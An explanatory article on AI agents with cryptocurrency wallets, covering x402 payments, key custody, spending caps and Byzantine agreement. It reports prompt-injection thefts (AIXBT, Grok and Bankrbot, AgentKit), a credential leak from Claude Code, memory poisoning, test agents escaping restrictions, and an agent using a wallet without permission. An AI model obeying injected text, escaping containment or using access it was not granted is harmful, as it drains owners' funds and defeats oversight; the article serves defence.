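# Giving AI agents access to money: cryptoeconomic mechanisms and their incentive problems

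## AI agents, digital money and networks with dishonest members

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) plans and carries out actions for someone, with little or no supervision of each step. Since 2024, developers have been giving these agents money. An agent with a funded account can buy data, computing power or help from a stronger model while it works, without anyone approving each purchase. Many of these payments run over public blockchains, where anyone can open an account and make payments without a bank.

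Designers of open networks expect some members to cheat, so they rely on cryptoeconomic mechanisms, which are rules that combine cryptography with rewards and penalties to make following a protocol more profitable than breaking it. These rules were developed for people and companies who want to keep their money. It is much less clear whether they can also make an AI agent act as its owner and the network's designers intended. The answer depends largely on whether the incentive has to influence the software, the person who runs it, or the person whose money it spends.

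### Agents, wallets and ledgers

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on autonomous financial agents, defines such an agent by four conditions. It keeps assets or means of payment over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and interacts with outside systems such as blockchains, exchanges and other agents. A trading bot with fixed rules does not qualify, and neither does an assistant that waits for a person to approve each transaction. Agents that do qualify vary in autonomy. Some work within a policy and humans review them from time to time, while others decide for themselves how to pursue a high-level goal within a few constraints.

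An AI agent has an owner and an operator. The owner is the person or firm the agent acts for and whose money it spends. The operator runs the agent and controls its model, prompt and keys. A developer who funds an agent and runs it on her own server is both, while the customer of a hosted agent service is only the owner.

A wallet is an account together with the key used to sign for it. On a blockchain, that key is one of a pair. The private key is a secret number that produces digital signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them. The account's address is derived from the public key. As Marino and Juels (2026) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, getting an address requires only a key pair, and one person can create many addresses. Because no name or passport is needed, a program can hold an account as easily as a person can.

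A blockchain is a shared ledger, and many computers keep identical copies of it. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes it as a replicated state machine. The computers agree on the order of transactions, and each then executes them by the same deterministic rules, so all arrive at the same balances. A transaction takes effect in full or not at all, and someone has to pay a fee, called gas, for the work it causes.

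A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. Nobody can change its code after deployment unless the author built in a way to do so. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency. It is usually a smart contract with a table of who holds how much. AI agents use dollar stablecoins, almost always USDC, which is issued by the American company Circle.

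### The path of one payment

Most of the evidence concerns x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It puts the payment inside an ordinary web request and is named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that had long been in web standards but that hardly anyone used.

Suppose an owner asks her agent to find out which of several suppliers faced a lawsuit this year, and to spend no more than ten dollars. She has put some USDC in its wallet. The agent splits up the job, finds a court-records service that sells single lookups, and requests one. The service replies with the 402 code, a price and an address to pay. If the agent decides to buy, its software uses the private key to sign an authorisation, a short message that fixes the payer, the recipient and the amount. It then sends the request again with the authorisation attached.

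A facilitator, an intermediary that handles the blockchain side of the payment, verifies the authorisation, broadcasts it and pays the gas fee. The USDC contract checks the authorisation again and moves the tokens, which settles the payment. The server then releases the record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence firm TRM Labs, notes that no human reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the broadcast. This leaves no point at which to apply a bank's usual safeguards, such as a confirmation step or a review queue.

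Settlement checks only that the signature matches the payer's address, the balance covers the amount, and the authorisation is valid and unused. It does not check whether the payment matches what the owner asked for. The USDC contract counts in millionths of a dollar, so five cents is 50,000. If the records service charges 50,000,000 and the agent takes that for five cents, the agent signs and fifty dollars leave the wallet. Every computer on the network executes the transfer and agrees on the result, so the ledger has worked as designed. A cap in the wallet itself would have stopped the payment, but the ten-dollar limit was only written in the prompt.

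*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated decision as a chain in which a person has an intent, someone turns the intent into a program, and the program turns inputs into outputs. A blockchain is one kind of "trusted computer", a system that gives assurance that the output came from running that program on those inputs. It gives no assurance that the program captures the intent. With an AI agent, more of the chain lacks assurance, because a language model interprets the owner's words afresh for each task and there is no fixed program for her to inspect beforehand.

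Mistakes are also hard to undo. Circle can block an address from using USDC, but this does not return money already sent. Marino and Juels write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen and that transactions can never be halted or reversed, but the claim about freezing is too strong for USDC.

Settlement also doesn't prove that the buyer received anything. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 377 problem reports from public software projects for agents with blockchain access, nine of which concern payment settlement. In one project, a server could check the payment authorisation and do the work without ever completing the payment. In another, a server rejected a payment that the buyer had properly authorised. Nine reports are too few to show how common such faults are, but they show that payment and delivery are separate events that software outside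 the ledger has to link.

### How much agents pay

The most quoted figure for this activity comes from Coinbase. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) report over 160 million agentic payments through x402 in the year before June 2026, and The Defiant's *Brian Armstrong says Coinbase processes USD1T in stablecoin payments annually* attributes that number to Coinbase's chief executive. Independent counts are of the same order of magnitude. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis found more than 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, on Base alone, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. Hodge counts 198.9 million since May 2025 by including two more blockchains, Solana and Polygon.

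More than 87% of the payments in the Chainalysis count were for less than ten cents. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million settlements in thirty days of x402 traffic on Base up to early August, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of 5.5 cents each. A standard American card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents would be more than five times that average payment, which is the main argument for using stablecoins here. Allen and colleagues think that the industry has shown such payments to be feasible but still needs to compare them quantitatively with centralised alternatives. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites a wider estimate by the firm Keyrock of $73 million in agent payments over a year. Visa processes $14.5 trillion, about 200,000 times as much.

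Owners seem to be getting more comfortable giving agents access to money. In late 2025, the median wallet in the Chainalysis data waited 73 days after receiving money before it paid for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was 18 minutes.

Far fewer of these payments have an AI agent or a real purchase behind them than the totals suggest. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. The usual signs of fake trading could not identify it here, because a genuine agent, like a script that trades with itself, is automated, pays at all hours and repeatedly pays the same fraction of a cent. The study instead checked whether the money ever reached someone outside the payer's control. It traced the transfers that fund the paying wallets, the payments themselves,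 and the transfers that move a seller's receipts onward. If the receipts return to the wallet that funded the buyers, no real purchase took place.

By this test, 21.2% of the settlements were fictitious. Another 63.8% took place inside a cluster of linked wallets, which may be fake trade or the internal bookkeeping of a company that hosts many customers' agents. In the remaining 15%, the money reached a party outside any cluster that the researchers could identify. The fictitious settlements made up 54% of the dollar value. Of the other $20.3 million, only $187,861 demonstrably went to an identifiable service, so the value of genuine trade lies somewhere between those two amounts.

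Hodge's cruder screens support the same conclusion. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the value by about half. He judged that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million looked like the work of agents. Both of his tests require a payer's amounts to vary, so they count an agent that buys one thing at one price as a script. His figures could well be too low as a result, but it would take a great many such agents to justify the headline numbers.

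Registration counts call for the same caution, because a registration may not represent a working agent. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, provides public registries in which agents can record an identity, collect feedback and ask for validation of their work. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities in early August 2026, and Zhang and colleagues give more than 550,000 by October. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with at least one declared service address.

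### Networks that expect cheating

An adversarial network is one whose designers assume that some members will lie, collude or attack, and that nobody can predict which. It is unrelated to generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning technique in which two neural networks train against each other. Four ideas recur in the design of adversarial networks.

A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol, including lying and telling different members different things. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if it stays correct while up to a stated number of its members have such faults.

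In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating multiple identities. On a blockchain, this takes little more than generating key pairs. The attack defeats any rule that gives each identity equal weight, such as a vote among members or an average of customer ratings.

Stake is money that a participant locks up as a deposit to take part in a protocol. The network pays validators to check transactions or other members' work. A validator can lose some or all of its stake after proven misconduct, a penalty called slashing.

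A protocol is incentive-compatible if each participant does best for itself by following the rules. Incentive compatibility predicts how a participant will behave only if the participant is pursuing the payoff the designers assumed.

That last condition is hard to apply to AI agents. A company that loses its deposit bears the loss and will want to avoid another. When an agent loses a deposit, its owner bears the loss, and whether the agent changes depends on how it was built and prompted, and on who reads the accounts.

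### Three relations that can each be misaligned

An agent with money depends on the relationships between owner and agent, between operator and network, and between a protocol's rules and its designers' purpose. Any one of these can fail while the other two work.

An agent can fail its owner by spending or earning money in ways the owner did not want. The fifty-dollar lookup is a mild case, and a simple error. Marino and Juels distinguish such errors from misalignment, in which the agent competently pursues something other than what people meant. In reward hacking, the agent meets the objective its developers set by taking a harmful shortcut. An agent told to collect retweets may discover that trolling works best, and one told to increase its cryptocurrency might launch a pyramid scheme. Training can also leave an agent with goals that nobody chose, and money is useful for nearly any goal.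 Marino and Juels wrote a position paper, and the pyramid scheme is a thought experiment, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

The best-known early case of an AI agent with access to money is Truth Terminal, which in 2024 had a wallet containing $GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency, or memecoin. After hearing about the token, the agent began to promote it, and the value of its holdings reportedly rose above a million dollars. The promotion helped move the price without any manipulation of the blockchain, and people bought $GOAT through valid transactions. Whether this was a failure of alignment depends on what the people behind the agent wanted, which the blockchain doesn't record.

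The problem between operator and network is that whoever runs an agent can gain at other members' expense. Even a perfectly obedient agent can cause this harm, because its operator can have it sell a service and deliver worthless work, or certify work it never checked. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, honest agents follow the protocol, while adversarial ones may behave arbitrarily, invent identities and coordinate with each other. By this definition, an agent that misreads a price and wastes its owner's money is still honest, while one that defrauds strangers as its owner wished is adversarial. A mechanism that only separates honest members from dishonest ones therefore does not protect owners from agents that serve them badly.

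It can also be hard to tell who the operator is. An ERC-8004 identity may belong to one address while a different wallet acts for it. Jin and colleagues traced a sample of 746 identities to only 605 distinct wallets. Hodge adds that owners can declare which agents are theirs, but that most do not and that nobody verifies the declarations.

Members of a network can follow every rule of its protocol and still defeat its purpose. In x402, for example, facilitators pay the gas, which makes it practical for an agent to spend a tenth of a cent but also makes empty payments almost free for the sender. Ling and colleagues calculate that reproducing all 136.7 million settlements on Base would cost about $355,583 in gas, roughly a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay. They call the settlement count a Goodhart metric, a measure that stops being informative once people have something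 to gain by raising it. Making members forfeit a deposit for breaking the rules would not stop an operator from inflating the count by repeatedly paying himself, because the rules allow it.

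## How an agent gets the power to pay and how that power is limited

A spending limit in a prompt, like the ten dollars in the court-records example, works only as long as the model follows it. A limit enforced outside the model still works when the model misreads a price or follows a stranger's instructions, but it has to control the agent's access to the private key. Whether it can do so depends on who holds that key.

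### Who holds the key

Developers use four main arrangements and sometimes combine them.

| Arrangement | Who can move the funds | What a deceived agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the key | The agent, and anyone who gets a copy of the key | Everything in the wallet |
| A service holds the key and applies a policy | The service, normally at the agent's request | Whatever the policy allows until someone steps in |
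| A smart-contract account gives the agent a restricted key | The agent within set limits, the owner without them | What is left of the agent's allowance |
| A human must co-sign | The agent and the human together | Nothing, unless the human approves a bad payment |

Leaving the private key with the agent takes the least work. Mao and colleagues report that in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, the model either controls the key directly or has delegated authority to sign. But a key is a number, and a copy works as well as the original. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret credentials from a settings file and leak them through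 "ping", a network command it could run without human approval. The same attack could have leaked a wallet key stored in that settings file.

In February 2026, the wallet key of an AI agent called Owockibot leaked. A thief with such a key can sign with any software and ignore the agent's rules, so the whole balance is at risk. Keeping less money in the wallet or using a key that the account accepts only for small payments would reduce the loss.

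A service can keep the key away from the model. The agent submits a payment request, and the service signs it if it satisfies certain rules, such as a daily maximum. The owner then has to trust the company that runs the service, because its staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems, may be able to move the money. She also has to set the rules, because a service that signs every request protects the key from theft but doesn't stop a deceived agent from sending money to the wrong person.

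A smart-contract account is a program on the blockchain. The owner keeps a master key and gives the agent a second key, which the program might accept only for payments of up to $20 a day, to listed addresses, until Friday. Every computer on the network applies these restrictions, so they also limit a thief who steals the agent's key. Support for this arrangement is patchy. Fireblocks, which stores digital assets for institutions, lists delegations (signed grants of limited authority) in its *x402 protocol reference* among the ways to pay through x402, but its own x402 agent cannot sign them.

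With co-signing, an account accepts a transaction only if both the agent and a person sign it. An agent that needs a co-signer falls outside Mao and colleagues' definition of an autonomous financial agent. Co-signing makes no sense for a five-cent purchase of data, because the person's time costs more than the data. It suits large, rare transfers, though people can be deceived too. *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) relays the exchange Bybit's disclosure that thieves took more than 400,000 ether and staked ether from a wallet that required several signatures. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that the North Korean group behind such thefts picks out employees with access to critical systems and approaches each with a tailored story, often a fake job offer.

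### An x402 payment, message by message

An agent's decision becomes a payment when the agent signs, and x402 shows exactly what the agent commits to by signing. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying weather data for 0.01 USDC. The messages follow the same sequence as in the court-records purchase.

1. The agent's software requests the data, and the server replies with the 402 code and a list of the payments it will accept. Each entry gives a token, a recipient and an amount.
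2. The software picks an entry and signs an authorisation for it. The authorisation includes a nonce, a number that is good for one use, so nobody can collect on it twice.
3. The software repeats the request with the authorisation in a field that the current version of the protocol calls PAYMENT-SIGNATURE. The server forwards it to a facilitator, which checks the signature without moving any money.
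4. The facilitator settles the payment, and the server returns the weather data with a receipt.

According to the documentation for Polygon, a blockchain that supports x402, the exchange takes two round trips between agent and server, and the buyer never signs up for anything. The facilitator never holds the funds. Neither the server nor the facilitator can take more than the signed amount or redirect it, so the buyer is better protected than when giving a merchant a card number that it could charge again.

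Payment can happen without delivery, or the reverse, because checking an authorisation and settling it are separate operations. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) traces several classes of fault to the gap between the two. If a server hands over its data after the check, the buyer's wallet may be empty by the time of settlement. The buyer can also lose money. The x402 rules prescribe a kind of USDC transfer that anyone with the signed authorisation can submit to the blockchain, although the underlying standard recommends a different kind when intermediaries are involved. If an outsider submits the authorisation first, the seller still gets the money, but the facilitator's own attempt fails because someone has already used the nonce. In a trial on a test network, *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* found that the server then responded with another 402. The agent had paid and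 received nothing, and an agent that signed again would pay twice.

Such faults can affect a lot of people at once because many sellers rely on the same few facilitators. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) tested 15 major facilitators against eight security rules. These facilitators together serve more than 60,000 sellers and 360,000 buyers. The paper derived four kinds of attack from the violations: taking goods without paying, stealing assets, blocking service, and making a facilitator waste money on gas.

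Any limit on an agent that pays this way has to apply before the signature, because afterwards anyone with the authorisation can complete the payment. A rule on the blockchain can use only amounts and addresses. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* notes that the ledger doesn't record the web exchange, so an x402 purchase looks like any other authorised USDC transfer there.

### Other protocols, and payments that can be undone

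The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers an earlier stage of the purchase. Mao and colleagues describe it as a layer on top of existing blockchain or conventional payment systems. Agents exchange "payment intents", machine-readable descriptions of the outcome they want, and negotiate over them before committing money. Software can then check the eventual payment against the intent, whereas x402 provides nothing to check it against. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues considered AP2 a proposal without a widely adopted implementation.

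They judged the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) the most mature of the protocols they reviewed. The payments company Stripe wrote it with Tempo, a blockchain built for stablecoin payments. MPP also uses the 402 code, and an agent can make a one-time payment much as it would with x402. It can also open a session by placing a deposit in escrow, where a program holds the money until the parties settle. During the session, the agent pays with signed vouchers that do not each need a blockchain transaction. Sessions are meant for services that charge continuously, such as a model streaming text. They also limit losses, because a deceived agent can waste only the deposit unless it opens another session.

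Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the underlying payment system, not on either protocol. Someone who disputes a card charge can ask the bank to take the money back from the merchant, so an owner who reviews the agent's payments at the end of the month can still recover it. A confirmed blockchain transfer has no such procedure, so the same owner would only discover the loss. Final payment helps sellers, who can serve an unknown buyer for a cent without worrying about a later dispute, but it means the owner's protection has to work before the money is sent.

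### Caps, approved recipients, delays and circuit breakers

A payment cap limits how much an agent can spend, either in one payment or over a period. A cap on single payments doesn't limit the total, because an agent allowed to spend $10 at a time can do so a thousand times. A daily cap limits the total spent each day, but it has to cover everything that can lead to a loss. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a token holder can grant an "approval", which lets another address withdraw tokens later. A cap that counts only outgoing transfers doesn't prevent the agent from granting an unlimited approval.

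A list of approved recipients stops an agent from sending money directly to anyone else, however persuasive they are. The list gives less protection if a recipient can pass the money on. For example, an agent that may pay only a well-known exchange can still use it to buy a worthless token from an attacker.

A delay holds a payment for some hours so that someone can cancel it. On 6 July 2026 an attacker drained the treasury of Bonk DAO, an organisation whose token holders vote on how to spend a common fund. According to the security company Hypernative (2026), the attacker needed only enough tokens to pass a proposal, and no fault in the code, because the transfer could follow the vote without a delay. A delay helps only if someone is watching, and it would prevent purchases that an agent needs to complete within seconds, so it makes most sense for payments above a threshold.

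A circuit breaker freezes spending when something looks wrong. It can trip automatically, for example when payments suddenly rise, or a person can trigger it. Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, had connected more than 50 trading agents to a trading service called Wasabi. After attackers took $5.9 million from Wasabi, Virtuals froze all deposits that relied on the service before Wasabi issued its second statement, as Rekt's *Wasabi Protocol* recounts.

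Suppose a wallet allows its agent to spend $1,000 a day and the owner reviews the payments once a week. An agent that goes wrong just after a review can lose up to $7,000 before the next one, whatever the cause. Daily reviews would reduce the maximum loss to $1,000, as would cutting the daily limit to a seventh. If the owner runs 50 of these agents on the same model and software with weekly reviews, a shared flaw could lose 50 × $7,000, or $350,000, in a week, even if every agent stayed within its limit.

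Linked failures make very large losses more likely. Say each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given week and loses its full $7,000 when it does. The expected loss is $3,500 a week whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, more than three agents will fail in the same week, losing more than $21,000, only about once in twelve years. If the agents always fail together, they will lose $350,000 about once every two years. An owner who tests one agent and multiplies its average loss by 50 can't detect this difference.

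A shared flaw in ordinary wallet software has already caused losses of this kind. In June 2026 the wallet SecondFi disclosed a fault in how it produced signatures that let anyone calculate a user's private key from public blockchain data. The security firm BlockSec reports that two attackers took about $2.4 million from 374 wallets, or roughly $6,400 per wallet on average. AI agents can also share flaws outside their wallet software. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* describes a misconfigured database that exposed the controls of every agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

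An owner with many agents therefore needs a limit on their combined spending. If the 50 agents together normally spend $2,000 a day, a breaker could freeze all the wallets when their total for the day reaches $5,000. A sudden failure would then cost $5,000 instead of $350,000. A thief who stayed just under the threshold could still take nearly $35,000 before the weekly review. Anyone able to trigger the breaker could also stop all 50 agents from spending.

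### A gift of 52 million tokens

The best-documented loss by an AI agent with a wallet involved no attack. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, ran on OpenClaw and posted on the social network X. Its owner, Nik Pash, gives the most detailed account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. In February 2026 he gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 and told it to have fun. Strangers created a memecoin in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money in its replies.

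Then the agent's conversation history became unusable. One message contained a tool name longer than the model provider's limit of 200 characters, and the provider rejected every request that included that message. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but a crash doesn't trigger that step. Pash had to start a new session. The agent could read its notes and old transcripts, from which it picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but it had no note of the 52 million tokens it already owned. When someone asked for four SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

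Pash puts the loss at about $450,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788, and the news site ForkLog gives about $250,000. Each figure is the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price, but the price of a thinly traded token falls quickly when someone tries to sell 5% of the supply. The recipient got about $40,000. Edge & Node's *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For* says he sold all the tokens before buyers ran out, while Whale Alert says he sold only some. Pash's net loss is harder to determine because the publicity increased trading in the token, and he earned fees on every trade. By his figures, the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of that day. Edge & Node raises the possibility that the incident was a marketing stunt.

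If the story is accurate, a cap on each transfer would have prevented the loss while still allowing the gifts that Pash enjoyed. A dollar limit requires a reliable price, which a days-old memecoin may not have, and a limit on only USDC or SOL would not have applied to the transfer. A maximum number of tokens, or a maximum share of the holding, would have been safer.

### Instructions from strangers

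In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where an agent will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text. A web page, an email or a seller's description of its service can carry an injected command. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* warns that attackers could use the directories where agents look for paid services to steer them to malicious sellers before any payment begins.

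An early case was an attack on AIXBT, an agent that trades and comments on cryptocurrencies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records that someone reportedly entered fraudulent prompts through the agent's dashboard and got it to transfer 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. Tools that many developers share can also be at fault. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) is one researcher's report on AgentKit, Coinbase's toolkit for agents with wallets. In the configuration the researcher tested, injected text could trigger transfers and practically unlimited approvals with no built-in human confirmation. The report includes a demonstration on a blockchain and says that Coinbase validated the finding.

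An attacker can also plant a false memory in an agent, so that a malicious instruction persists after the conversation ends. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac, in which a malicious document or website caused the app to store instructions in its memory and then send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. That attack took data, but an agent that keeps payment instructions or suppliers' addresses in its memory has the same weakness. Its owner could lose money even after checking the prompt for a new task and finding nothing wrong.

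Two thefts in May 2026 show how easily text can authorize spending. Bankr provides a trading bot, Bankrbot, that people can use by posting on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, including the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports, citing Bankr's developer, that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. Grok replies to the public, so strangers could try to influence what the wallet's apparent owner posted.

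An attacker posted a message in Morse code. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the message tricked Grok and Bankrbot into transferring 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. Nobody had stolen a key, but according to CryptoSlate, a membership token in the wallet had expanded the transfers Bankr allowed from it.

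On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 customers' wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to repay all losses. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, suspected the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, and that he identified three addresses linked to the attacker that held $440,000. The addresses might also have held other money, so this sum is not a measure of the loss. The cause is uncertain. Bankr's advice to victims, which BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* summarises, included creating new recovery phrases on clean devices and scanning for malware. These steps protect against stolen keys but not against a chatbot that follows strangers' instructions.

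The right remedy depends on how the attacker got in. If the attacker went through the bot, a cap of $1,000 a day on each wallet would have limited the first day's loss to $14,000, and a list of approved recipients might have prevented it. If the attacker had the keys, only limits enforced by the accounts themselves would have helped.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should stop relying on the model to resist such attacks. An operating system confines each program to certain files and functions and checks its requests, because any program might misbehave. The paper proposes the same for AI agents. A small, predictable piece of software called a reference monitor would check every action the model requests against a written policy. It would block forbidden actions even if the model were manipulated, mistaken or pursuing its own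 goals.

The main evidence for this position is that persistent attackers have kept finding ways around the alternative defences. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions that appear inside data, marked the boundary between instructions and data, and used other models to detect injected text. The paper acknowledges that such defences can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks. It also analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents and finds that each violated at least one established security principle, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs. It does not test the proposed protections against those attacks, so its claim that they would have prevented many is an informed judgement. Allen and colleagues take a similar position and expect defences within the model to become inadequate as agents gain access to more infrastructure.

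This approach suits payments better than most other things AI agents do. The paper concedes that nobody knows how to translate a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" reliably into a formal policy, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. A payment rule can instead refer to amounts, addresses and dates, which a wallet can compare exactly. But the wallet, like the ledger, can't check whether a purchase was what the owner wanted, so an agent with a ten-dollar limit could still spend eight dollars on the wrong company's court records.

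One objection is that capable agents will get around any limits placed on them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but a shared service they could use to download software packages was able to make outside requests for them. The paper attributes the escape to poor implementation of its principles and does not regard it as evidence against containment. That reading is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every indirect route in a large system, though a wallet has far fewer functions to secure.

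Limits on one wallet do not restrict other wallets that an agent might obtain. The AI Incident Database records an OpenAI report from June 2026 about an internal agent that needed to pay fees on an Ethereum test network. The agent derived a private key from a recovery phrase publicly known among developers and used the corresponding wallet without permission. Test-network tokens have no real value, but a cap on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented this.

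Another objection is that tight limits remove the autonomy people want from an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that taking in new instructions during a task is often necessary and not in itself malicious. An agent using an unfamiliar service, for example, has to read its instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also says that banning agents from following such instructions would be too restrictive for many tasks, and it describes adjusting permissions safely during a task as an unsolved problem. Owners notice the loss of autonomy too. Pash kept his agent away from money and other people for weeks, then gave it the wallet, writing that "harmless is boring".

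A cap on the size of each payment restricts an agent far less than a list of approved recipients. Such a list defeats much of the purpose of x402, which lets an agent buy from a seller it has just found. More than 87% of the x402 payments that Chainalysis counted were for less than ten cents, so even a ten-cent cap would have allowed most of them. Both limits are more of a problem for an agent that trades a large portfolio, because it needs to move large sums and respond to opportunities that its owner did not foresee. Its owner can still choose how much money to put in the wallet.

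## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty or lying

Limits on a wallet only work if the ledger that enforces them is correct. A blockchain has no central administrator, and some of the computers that maintain it may be faulty or dishonest. If those computers could convince two sellers that each had received an agent's last ten dollars, both would deliver but only one would get paid. So the honest computers have to agree on a single record, whatever the others do.

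Researchers have also proposed having groups of AI agents make joint decisions even if some members are dishonest, such as whether a piece of work is good enough to justify releasing the money held for it. The mathematics behind blockchains is much more useful for keeping a ledger than for making judgements like this.

### The Byzantine generals

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) posed the problem for computers that control machinery. Several processors each hold a value, such as a clock reading, and exchange messages one-to-one. A faulty processor may report different values to different processors. The working processors must all end up with the same list of values, and the list must show the correct value for each working processor. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as all the working processors record the same entry.

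Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold this as a story about an army. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the one he sent.

Three generals cannot reach agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims the order was "retreat". Either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the messages look the same in both cases. The commander might be loyal, so the lieutenant has to attack. The other lieutenant has to obey the order he received for the same reason, so a traitorous commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

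Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard, then follows the majority of his three reports. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, he might send "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third. But the lieutenants are then all loyal and pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three reports and attack.

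A group of n members, up to f of them faulty, can reach agreement if n is at least 3f + 1, and cannot otherwise. Four members can tolerate one faulty member, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three. Pease and colleagues proved this, and their procedure for reaching agreement takes f + 1 rounds of messages.

Lamport and colleagues' result depends on the assumptions that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members can detect a missing message. The bound also requires a known list of members, because anyone who can add fake members can push the share of liars past a third.

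Digital signatures make agreement possible with any number of traitors, provided that messages still arrive on time. If the commander signs his order, a lieutenant cannot pretend that it said something else. Blockchains use signatures throughout, but many still need more than two-thirds of their validators to be honest because they run on the internet, where messages can take arbitrarily long.

### Why two conflicting payments cannot both pass

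On the internet, a faulty computer that has stopped answering looks the same as an honest one with a slow connection. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why this brings back the 3f + 1 bound even with signatures. Since f of the n members may never answer, the group must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f. But the silent members may be honest and slow, so f of those who answered may be liars. The honest answers outnumber the dishonest ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

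With n = 3f + 1 members, a decision needs signatures from 2f + 1 of them, a group known as a quorum. Any two quorums overlap, because together they contain more signatures than there are members:

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

The two quorums therefore share at least f + 1 members. At most f members are faulty, so at least one shared member is honest. An honest member never signs two conflicting decisions, so two conflicting decisions cannot both get a quorum.

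Suppose four validators keep a ledger and the fourth is dishonest. An agent's operator tries to send the same 10 USDC to seller A and to seller B. Each payment needs three signatures. Validators 1, 2 and 4 sign the payment to A. Validator 4 also signs the payment to B, and validator 3 might sign it if it has not yet seen the payment to A. The third signature would have to come from validator 1 or 2, but both refuse because they have already signed the payment to A.

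With only three validators and a quorum of two, the dishonest one could sign the payment to A with one honest validator and the payment to B with the other. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this, but then any validator could stop every payment by not signing. Computer scientists call the two goals safety, which means never confirming conflicting results, and liveness, which means continuing to make progress.

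Castro and Liskov turned this argument into a working system. One computer, the primary, gives each request a number. The others check the request and tell each other which request they have seen under that number. Each computer waits for a quorum of matching messages in two successive exchanges before it carries out the request. The second exchange preserves the order of requests if the group has to replace a failed primary. The requester accepts a result once f + 1 computers have returned it, because at least one of them is honest.

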